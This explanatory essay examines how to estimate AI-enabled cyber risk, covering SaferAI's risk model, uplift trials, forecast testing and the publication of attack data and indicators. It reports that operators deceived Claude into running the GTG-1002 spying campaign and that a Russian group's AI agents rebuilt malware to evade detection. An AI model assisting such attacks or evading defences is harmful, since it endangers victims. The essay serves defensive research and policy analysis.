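In seven of the nine scenarios, expected losses were higher with the best AI of late 2025 than without AI. The largest proportional rise was in phishing by amateurs. Expected losses rose further for a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks. In some scenarios AI mostly increased the number of attacks, and in others it made attacks more likely to succeed or more damaging.

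The ransomware scenario also shows why a defender might want such a model. Without AI, attackers were more likely to fail at gaining higher privileges than at moving between machines, but with the AI of late 2025, moving between machines became the harder step. If that is right, the manufacturer's separate payroll network is now worth relatively more. A defender couldn't have inferred this from a benchmark score alone, though here the inference rests on the judgement of nine people.

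Expected losses fell instead in two cases: when states used AI for spying, and when criminals used it for ransomware against large companies. Claude wrote that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, but Murray and colleagues found another cause in the arithmetic. For quantities such as the number of attackers, they calculated the mean by adding the lowest value, four times the best guess and the highest value, then dividing by six. With invented values of 10, 20 and 210, the mean is 50. Keeping the best guess but narrowing the range to between 10 and 30 lowers the mean to 20. Claude often gave narrower ranges than the starting estimates, so some of the fall in calculated risk came only from lower stated uncertainty.

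The ransomware scenario is the only one with both human and AI estimates. Their probability estimates differed by 6% on average. Claude's estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower than the human ones. Because the risk model multiplies its factors, the estimated increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. Nobody knows which estimates were closer to the truth. Some of the human answers were odd too. One expert gave a value for attackers with AI that was a third of the value without it, and another gave the same estimate for every task from the easiest to the hardest.

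The team advises against basing decisions on the exact numbers and suggests that comparing scenarios or steps may be more useful. Even these comparisons need care, because eight scenarios depend on Claude's estimates. The model assumes that attackers have full access to the AI's abilities, so it leaves out the effect of safeguards.

The results are also dated, because "best AI" meant a model that solved 55% of Cybench and one that solved 12.5% of BountyBench. GPT-6.2 Astra, which broke into AISI's hardest range in every run, is probably closer to the hypothetical AI that solves everything. Once a model solves everything, the method can't distinguish it from a better one. SaferAI is working on adding cyber ranges, transcripts and incident trackers to its indicators.

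The model estimates worldwide losses in each scenario, and dividing them by the number of similar firms gives the manufacturer only an average. A firm that requires a physical key at every login would have to substitute its own estimate of an attacker's chance of getting in. The model's structure allows this, but SaferAI points out that data on how often each step succeeds, by type of attacker and defender, are rare.

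### Many small questions or one large one

A commenter named Fabien, replying to SaferAI's summary, doubted that asking experts about each step helps. He would describe the AI to them in full and ask directly how much damage to expect. They could then account for effects that the multiplication leaves out, such as profitable attacks attracting more attackers and heavy losses pushing companies to spend more on defence.

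SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that they may each imagine a different scenario when asked a broad one. The steps also show where the risk comes from. Fabien answered that agreement on the steps may hide disagreement about the total, because the organisers chose how to combine them. SaferAI accepts that its model treats the factors as independent, and says it would like to try both methods and use one to check the other.

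There is some evidence on this from a different risk, worms that spread by themselves and destroy or lock data. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) of GovAI, a non-profit research organisation, used both methods in a small survey of cybersecurity experts and superforecasters. Respondents' estimates of the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 were roughly in line with history. Their median estimates of the total damage from all such worms, assuming no further progress in AI, were $15 billion (experts) and $10 billion (superforecasters). Halstead and Righetti found these totals implausible because they are about ten times what past worms would suggest.

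So a direct question can work, but perhaps not when people have to add up a wide range of possible losses in their heads. This favours breaking the problem up at least a little, though it gives no reason to prefer 50 questions to five.

### Early warning or observed attacks

The case for benchmarks is that they can reveal an ability before it harms anyone. AI companies' safety policies mostly depend on this, since a test result above some threshold triggers extra safeguards. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) gives the example of Magic, an AI company that set its threshold at a tenfold cut in the cost of attacks.

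Others want evidence that attackers actually benefit. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) argues that an assessment must also cover whether attackers adopt a tool and how much damage it lets them do. Lukošiūtė and Swanda found that models usually complied with requests for help with cyber tasks and were moderately accurate, but judged the risk only moderate because the help gave attackers a limited advantage. In a peer-reviewed study described in the University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*, researchers concluded that criminals are experimenting with AI but not yet getting real benefits from it, and told industry "don't panic yet". They prepared the study for a workshop in June 2026, before that autumn's reports of agent-run attacks.

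A strict rule that only observed attacks count leaves out any new kind of attack. For example, incident counts wouldn't include a catastrophic cyberattack on the American power grid until one happened. GovAI's *Threat Modeling* lists a report by Matthew van der Merwe on such an attack, which would have to cut off power to about 100 million people for roughly a week. That is about 10,000 times as much disruption as any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused.

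Benchmarks do better here, but their record is mixed. A model first completed AISI's 32-step range in April 2026, seven months before Google reported a fully automated attack, which looks like a useful warning. But the GTG-1002 operation took place in September 2025, before any model had completed the range. A model that can't complete such a test on its own may still be dangerous when people supervise it.

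Combining the two kinds of evidence doesn't solve the problem of novelty either. If nobody has attempted an attack, the starting number of attempts is zero, and it stays zero whatever uplift it is multiplied by. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this and say entirely new threats need another method.

Rare, very large losses make past incidents an unreliable guide to exposure, because the historical average depends heavily on luck. Since 2009, only two data-destroying worms have caused damage of $1 billion or more: WannaCry, at about $1 billion, and NotPetya, at about $10 billion, both in 2017. Over the 17 years to 2025, that averages about $650 million a year. But an accidental off switch halted WannaCry after seven hours, and Halstead and Righetti think that slightly different versions of either worm could have cost around $100 billion. One such event would have raised the average to about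 $6 billion a year or more.

Benchmarks don't include losses, so they can't help estimate how large losses might be. A risk model can include very large losses, but only if somebody estimates them well, and people are bad at this. In SaferAI's ransomware scenario, the human estimates were so skewed that a few extreme draws pulled the mean above the range containing the middle half of the results.

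Expected loss can also hide the risk of a ruinous loss, which matters most to a firm. A 40% chance of losing $500,000 and a 1% chance of losing $20 million both come to $200,000 a year, but only the second might bankrupt the manufacturer. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns against settling too early on "simplified risk scores". Reporting the chance of losing more than a certain amount would avoid much of this problem, and Murray and colleagues suggest decision-makers may prefer it.

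All of these approaches handle changing defences poorly. A benchmark keeps the defences it was built with, and incident data reflect past defences. A model could let defences change, but SaferAI's holds them constant, on the grounds that attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* likewise sets AI's benefit to defenders at zero, though it acknowledges that the same abilities can improve patching and detection.

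That assumption is reasonable for the first few weeks after a new model appears, but much less so for a whole year. Halstead and Righetti expect better AI to raise the risk from worms for two weeks to three months, while users are still installing patches. After that, better AI could raise or lower the risk, as developers use it to remove flaws before release. A yearly estimate that counts only the attackers' gains may therefore get the size of the change wrong, and possibly its direction.

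On present evidence, incident data are the best source for starting rates and ordinary losses, and benchmarks for abilities that attackers haven't used yet. Using both makes sense, but the numbers that link them are still based mostly on opinion.

### Experiments with and without AI

Controlled studies can replace some of those opinions with measurements. In RAND's trial for AISI, 157 people, half of them using AI, attempted cyber challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. Most differences between the groups in completing whole attack chains were small enough to be due to chance. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and five among people with technical backgrounds. Hardly anyone finished the harder chains, with or without AI.

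RAND published the trial on 28 May 2026. Four weeks later, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reported that Claude Code had solved all the same challenges in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total. It needed only simple instructions and a little supervision. The agent did the work itself, whereas the trial had tested people consulting a chatbot. Even so, anyone who had put the trial's results into a risk model in May would have badly underestimated what a novice could do in June.

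Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, tested more capable people. They recruited 40 penetration testers, who look for weaknesses with the owner's permission, and paired them mainly by experience. One randomly chosen member of each pair could use Claude Code running a DeepSeek model. Everyone had eight hours on an identical copy of a network. Thirteen of the 20 testers with AI got results on the internal machines, compared with three of the 20 without.

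The same AI also worked on the network by itself. It scored 76 points for the weaknesses it found, compared with an average of 66 for testers with AI and 27 for those without, but it never got into the internal network. Its score makes it look more dangerous than the average tester using it, even though it ranks last by access to the machines a company most wants to protect. This is the clearest experimental evidence that a score can mislead about the chance of a serious break-in, even when it comes from a realistic task.

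Multiplying the manufacturer's chance of a break-in by 4.3, the ratio of 13 to three, would be a mistake. The ratio comes from one network and a small group of testers, and a different group might have produced a much smaller or larger one. It also leaves out any change in the number of attempts.

That number depends partly on who benefits most. RAND's results hint that novices do, which could bring in new attackers. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports the opposite from a hacking competition run by the training company Hack The Box. AI-assisted elite teams completed up to 4.1 times as many tasks as human-only ones, while less skilled teams did worse. The organisers didn't assign AI at random, so the 120 teams that used it may have already differed from the other 958. The two studies also used different tools, and an agent may be harder to use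 than a chatbot.

### Testing the forecasts

These experiments can check one term of the formula. To find out whether a model predicts losses, someone has to publish its forecast in advance and compare it with what happens. *Quantitative AI risk assessment* says that SaferAI has not yet compared its models with real incidents, and invites people with incident data to help.

Halstead and Righetti's survey comes closer, because it contains forecasts for 2026. The median expert put the chance of a $10 billion worm at about 12% if AI didn't improve further, and at 41% if an openly available AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to write exceptionally powerful exploits. AI improved a great deal in 2026, but no study showed that an openly available model had reached that level, so the year's events can't show whether either forecast was right.

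Even with matching conditions, a year without such a worm would favour the first forecast only slightly, because such a year has an 88% chance under the first and a 59% chance under the second. The survey's forecasts of AI progress are easier to judge. The median expert expected AI to give hackers this ability in 2031, and the median superforecaster in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now call both dates conservative, because of the exploits that Anthropic's Claude Mythos wrote in early 2026. If experts in 2025 underestimated AI progress in general, a model that relies on their forecasts would predict higher losses too late.

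More common attacks are better for testing. In the invented example, the manufacturer would have about a 30% chance of a year without a successful attack before improving its defences (0.97 to the power of 40) and an 82% chance afterwards, so it couldn't learn much from one such year. An insurer with 1,000 such customers would expect about 1,200 successful attacks a year before the improvements and 200 afterwards, and could detect the difference within weeks.

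Insurers also know what the attacks cost. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI, notes that public incident databases rarely if ever include exact dollar costs, which leaves insurers' private records as the likely source. Claims omit uninsured losses, and a change in what policies cover can look like a change in attacks. But claims have a large advantage over most data on AI-enabled attacks, because they can be used to check a forecast of total losses without knowing whether the attackers used AI. That knowledge is needed only to estimate how much of the loss to attribute to AI.

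A fair test would score each term as well as the total. Otherwise, a model that predicts twice as many attempts as occur and half the true chance of success would look perfect, because the two errors cancel out. The model should also beat a simple baseline, such as assuming that next year's losses will equal this year's. If a forecast that uses benchmark scores can't do that, the scores haven't improved the insurer's estimate, even if they describe the AI well.

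## Publishing attack data: verification, privacy and misuse

An outsider would need the insurer's claims and the AI company's scores for individual accounts to run that comparison, and companies seldom publish either. They have some good reasons to withhold them, since the records can identify victims and a detailed account of one attack may help someone carry out another. But secrecy leaves everyone else relying on figures that only the publisher can check.

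How much a company would have to release depends on what people want to check. To interpret the rise in Anthropic's risk scores, readers mainly need the number of accounts in each half-year, which the company could publish without identifying anyone. To find out how much of an attack the AI carried out, they may need the prompts.

### Five levels of detail

| Material | Who gains | Whose privacy is at stake | What an attacker might learn |
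|---|---|---|---|
| Totals by technique | Researchers, and defenders setting priorities | Almost nobody's, unless a total is very small | Which kinds of misuse the company notices |
| Anonymised records, one per actor | Researchers who want to redo the analysis | Account holders, including any whom the company banned by mistake | Whether the company caught them, and how it rated them |
| Indicators of compromise | Defenders looking for the same intruder | Victims, and owners of hijacked servers | Which of their servers and files defenders know about |
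| Prompts and logs | Researchers studying what the AI contributed | Users, victims and people named in stolen files | Working methods, including ways round safeguards |
| Test tasks with solutions | Evaluators and AI developers | Usually nobody's | Answers to the test, and sometimes a working attack |

Anthropic's Navigator stays at the first level. Guru and colleagues anonymised the data and published counts, averages and correlations, so a reader can check some of the arithmetic but can't recompute any account's score. Anonymised records for each actor wouldn't be enough to recompute the scores either, because they draw on Anthropic's safety classifiers and internal threat intelligence. Publishing a classifier's output for each account could show attackers what it misses.

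Anthropic could still release much more at the first level. It could publish the average points for the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution and the impact in each half-year, so that readers could see which of the three drove the rise in risk. Each of these six averages would be based on hundreds of accounts.

### The dispute over missing indicators

Anthropic's November 2025 report on GTG-1002, the spying operation run largely through Claude Code, drew sharp public criticism for including no indicators of compromise. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, the British security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that there was "nothing in the report" that defenders could act on. He added that the techniques were all standard and that tools to detect them already existed.

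The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a security specialist known as djnn, who expected file fingerprints, server addresses and a list of ATT&CK techniques. The article notes that the security firm Volexity had published indicators a month earlier for another group it believed was using language models. A news article reproduced in the AI Incident Database says the website BleepingComputer asked for technical information about the attacks and got no answer.

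Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the company had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others with which it had agreements, but hadn't wanted to give them to the general public. Anthropic's Logan Graham gave Congress a similar account in December 2025. He included other leading AI companies among the partners in his written testimony, published in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026).

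This answer is reasonable for the partners, who could search their own systems, but not for anyone else. A manufacturer without an agreement couldn't check whether the same group had got into its network, and independent researchers couldn't test Anthropic's account. Klein didn't explain the decision in the interview. Anthropic had banned the attackers' accounts weeks earlier, so the common concern that publication would warn them was a fairly weak reason for secrecy. Protecting victims or a continuing investigation would have been a better one.

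But publishing the indicators would have proved less than some critics hoped. A victim that finds one of the group's server addresses in its logs has evidence that the group broke in, but not that Claude, rather than a person, chose the commands. Jen Easterly, a former head of the American cybersecurity agency CISA, asked for evidence on the second point. She wanted to see prompts, code samples and failures, and to know how often people had to step in. This material is much riskier to publish than a list of addresses, because the operators' prompts include the deception that got Claude to cooperate. Anthropic could have published much of what Beaumont requested without releasing the material Easterly wanted.

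Anthropic has since released more. In June 2026, Guru and colleagues named several of the ATT&CK techniques that GTG-1002 used, which partly answers djnn. Anthropic's September 2026 report lists indicators for several other groups, including a Russian spying operation and suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters extortion group. It covers operations the company disrupted from December 2025 onwards, so it doesn't include indicators for GTG-1002.

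The Russian operation also suggests that some indicators will lose their value faster. Its AI agents tested its malware against security products and, if it was detected, rebuilt it until it wasn't. A published file fingerprint may still help a victim discover an old break-in, but it would do little to stop the next version of the malware.

### How an anonymous record can identify someone

Suppose Anthropic released a row for each banned account, with the holder's region, the month of the ban and the techniques used, but no name. Suppose also that 12 of the accounts used a certain rare technique. Ten regions and 12 months give 120 combinations. If the 12 accounts are spread at random across them, each has about a 91% chance of being the only one with its region and month.

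To name the only person counted in a table cell, a reader needs a fact from another source, such as a newspaper report that police in one region arrested a student in March for an attack using the technique. If only one row matches the report, the reader then learns which other techniques the student used and how dangerous Anthropic thought the student was. If Anthropic had banned a professional security tester by mistake, the tester's employer might identify the tester's row in the same way.

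The row may also point to the wrong party. If an attacker used a small company's stolen API key, the dataset could record the company as the attacker.

Publishing fewer details makes it harder to match a row to an attacker. Without regions, there is an average of one account per month, and the chance that an account is the only one in its month falls to about 38%. Also replacing months with quarters lowers the chance of a lone account to about 4%. But the list of techniques could still identify an account. The median account in Anthropic's data used 16 of 482 techniques, so two accounts would seldom have exactly the same list. Someone who knew several of an attacker's techniques might find the right row without a date or region. To prevent this, Anthropic would have to merge or remove techniques, which are the main reason anyone would want the data.

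Re-identification has already happened with a different Anthropic dataset. In December 2025, the company published interviews with 1,250 professionals about their use of AI, after redacting some details. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) examined the 125 interviews with scientists. Twenty-four seemed to mention published work, and Li used AI agents with web search to link six of those to specific publications. Some were single-author theses, which identified the interviewee. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026), a separate study of the same interviews, also confirmed six cases, though they may not be the same six.

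Anthropic told Li that the participants had agreed to the release of their transcripts and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". That defence wouldn't work for attack logs, because the victims haven't agreed to their release. Scientists are easier to identify than most people because they publish the work they talk about. Attackers mostly try not to leave such a public record, so removing names from their prompts may protect them better than their victims, who have websites, staff pages and sometimes press coverage of the break-in.

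### Small cells and added noise

The simplest protection is to leave out small cells. If Anthropic hid every cell with fewer than five accounts, the 12 accounts in the example would almost certainly be left out of the table. Hiding small cells mostly removes rare behaviour, which may be what defenders most want to know about. Remote services, one of the markers of the highest-risk actors on Anthropic's map, is rare enough to be hidden too.

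Readers can sometimes recover a hidden number by subtraction. The map shows 54 accounts with lateral movement. If a regional table listed 52 of them across nine regions and hid the count for the tenth, readers could work out that the tenth had two. The publisher would also have to hide a second region's count, even if that count was safe to publish on its own.

Another method, differential privacy, adds random noise to each count so that the published results depend very little on any one account. For a single count, a common setting changes the figure by one account on average, which matters little when the true count is 54. But an account with 50 techniques affects 50 counts. To hide that account across the whole map, the simplest version needs about 50 times as much noise, and a count of 54 could easily be published as 10 or 100. More refined versions need less noise, and so would a map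 with only the 14 tactics. Anthropic could therefore publish a few totals with a strong privacy guarantee, but probably not a detailed map of rare techniques.

### Clio and the cost of summaries

Conversations are harder to protect than counts. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to study how people use Claude without staff reading their conversations. An AI model first summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. The system then groups similar summaries and drops any group with too few accounts or conversations. A model describes each remaining group, and another check removes descriptions that still contain private information. Analysts see the descriptions and the size of each group.

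In a test on 19,476 invented conversations, Clio put 94% into the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. That is accurate enough to describe ordinary use, but it may not be enough to measure attacks, because they are rare. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 conversations involve hacking, and a system finds 94 of them but also mislabels 1% of the rest as hacking. The hacking category would then contain 94 real cases and 999 innocent ones.

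Anthropic warns of a related bias in its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026). Clio's instructions favour clear descriptions of harmful behaviour, so the system flags some harmless conversations, and a group's label can sound more harmful than its typical conversation. Running Clio twice on the same data also produces different groups. Anthropic advises against using the descriptions to measure how common a harm is, which is the purpose of counting AI-enabled attacks.

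The minimum group size creates a more basic problem by removing rare cases. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio isn't useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse. An operation like GTG-1002, run from a small number of accounts, could easily be missing from the results. For safety investigations, Anthropic therefore switches off the minimum sizes and the final privacy check, and can trace the results back to accounts. Only a few authorised employees may see these results. The privacy-protected output, if given to outsiders, might omit the most serious attacks.

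Researchers also disagree about how well the protections work. Before publishing data from Clio in August 2026, Anthropic gave specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users, and they identified none. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio and extracted the medical history from up to 65% of the invented conversations they targeted. They argue that the Imperial audit assumed too weak an attacker. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult for the likely reward.

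Anthropic may be right about ordinary conversations, but the stricter assumption seems wiser for attack data, because some of the people in the dataset are professional hackers with a strong motive to find out what the company knows about them.

### Test sets that outsiders can check

Test tasks raise fewer privacy problems, since their designers usually invent the company and its staff. Outsiders can check public tasks, but these tend to leak into training data, as SWE-bench Verified's did. Keeping tasks private makes leaks less likely but prevents outsiders from checking them. Even then, to test a model that runs only on its developer's servers, an evaluator has to send the tasks there, so they aren't completely private.

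Some solutions are also dangerous to publish. Revealing the answer to a puzzle on an invented network mostly just spoils the puzzle, but some benchmarks, such as Irregular's FrontierCyber, use real systems, where a solution may be a working attack on software that people still rely on. FrontierCyber's designers have good reason to keep such a solution secret at least until the software's maker has fixed the flaw.

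One compromise is to publish a random sample of the tasks and keep the rest private. Outsiders can then judge the quality of the sample, and a model that does much better on the public tasks may have seen them in training. Suppose a test has 50 public tasks and 150 private ones, and a model solves 35 of the public tasks (70%) and 84 of the private ones (56%). Even without leakage, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 8% of the time. Most cyber benchmarks are too small for this check to detect anything but heavy leakage.

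Evaluators can also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the private tasks before testing begins, and release the tasks after retiring them. Anyone can then check the released tasks against the fingerprint, which would show that nobody swapped them after seeing the scores, though not that the tasks were good or that nobody leaked them. The wait needn't be long, because many tests now become too easy for the best models within a year or two.

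### Sharing with some people but not everyone

Several schemes let selected outsiders see material that nobody would want to put on the web:

| Route | What it collects | Who sees it | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's research pilot | About 250,000 Claude conversations per study | Outside researchers see only grouped results | The grouped results, with some redactions, and the researchers' findings |
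| MITRE's AI Incident Sharing | Reports of attacks on AI-enabled systems and accidents involving them | MITRE, and approved members in anonymised form | No individual reports as a matter of course |
| Exchanges between laboratories | Indicators, techniques and findings | Companies and agencies with agreements | What each company chooses to publish |
| California's SB 53 | Short reports of critical safety incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services | An anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
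| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Reports of critical safety incidents | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | A yearly report |

Anthropic's pilot, described in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), comes closest to independent research on an AI company's logs. Teams from Stanford, Oxford and the testing organisation METR wrote their own questions, which were answered for each conversation using Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. The researchers never saw the conversations. They could publish findings that embarrassed Anthropic, which could review their work only for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy.

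The pilot's rule for handling misuse would also suit cyberattacks, although the pilot wasn't about them. Anthropic told the researchers what users had attempted but withheld descriptions of how they got around the safeguards. In each study, it altered or removed fewer than 4% of the groups it reviewed.

The sample would be much less suitable for a study of attacks. It left out API users, so it would miss an attacker running a framework on stolen API keys. The Claude Code conversations came only from consumers who had let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. The researchers also couldn't read individual conversations to check Clio's results. They first tested their questions on a public set of chats, but some that worked there gave misleading results on Claude's data.

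A better way to check the Navigator would be to let a few vetted analysts read Anthropic's summaries on its premises. They could relabel a random 100 of the 832 accounts without seeing the original labels. If they agreed with Anthropic's risk tier for 80 of them, the agreement rate across all 832 would probably be between 72% and 88%. Publishing that rate would show the public how reliable the labels are without any records leaving Anthropic's premises.

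MITRE launched its incident-sharing scheme in October 2024 (MITRE, 2024). Anyone can report an incident, and MITRE then considers the sender's organisation for membership of the group that receives anonymised reports. IT Brew's *MITRE debuts AI incident sharing initiative* (2024) describes the scheme as a way for businesses to reveal AI security problems they might otherwise keep hidden. According to *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024), useful details include the AI components and users affected, the attacker, and how the incident was detected. The scheme builds on STIX, a standard format for exchanging threat data.

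MITRE's incident sharing mainly covers cases where the AI belongs to the victim. A company whose chatbot leaked data could report that, but a manufacturer whose clerk fell for an AI-written email might not qualify. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2025) planned to share incidents faster and to record more malicious uses of AI in ATLAS. A year later, Cunningham and Dotter reported more than 20 new public case studies and a first rapid response report. They didn't say how many incidents members had shared, so outsiders can't tell whether the exchange is working.

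Companies can also share information with governments voluntarily. Under CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025), they send it to CISA, which checks, combines and anonymises it before deciding what defensive action to take.

Exchanges between laboratories are better suited to AI-enabled attacks, particularly when one attacker uses several companies' models, as in the Mexican breach. In his testimony to the House Committee on Homeland Security, Graham called for stronger channels between AI companies and the government, like those that exist for critical infrastructure. Almost none of the information shared in these ways becomes public. But the companies could ask a trusted organisation to compare their lists of attackers and publish only the number that appear on more than one. Researchers could then use the method from wildlife surveys to estimate how many attackers every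 company had missed, without learning the identity of any attacker on the lists.

Laws can require reports from companies that wouldn't volunteer them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it. New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour deadline.

But California's threshold for cyberattacks is very high. The law covers an attack only if a model carried it out without meaningful human oversight and it contributed to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. GTG-1002 almost certainly wouldn't have counted, because people approved its main steps and nobody has reported damage on that scale. The other accounts on Anthropic's map probably wouldn't have counted either.

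The reports are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders may see only the yearly summary. Even the summary may be hard to anonymise. So few companies build such models that if the state received only one report in a year, many readers could guess which company had sent it.
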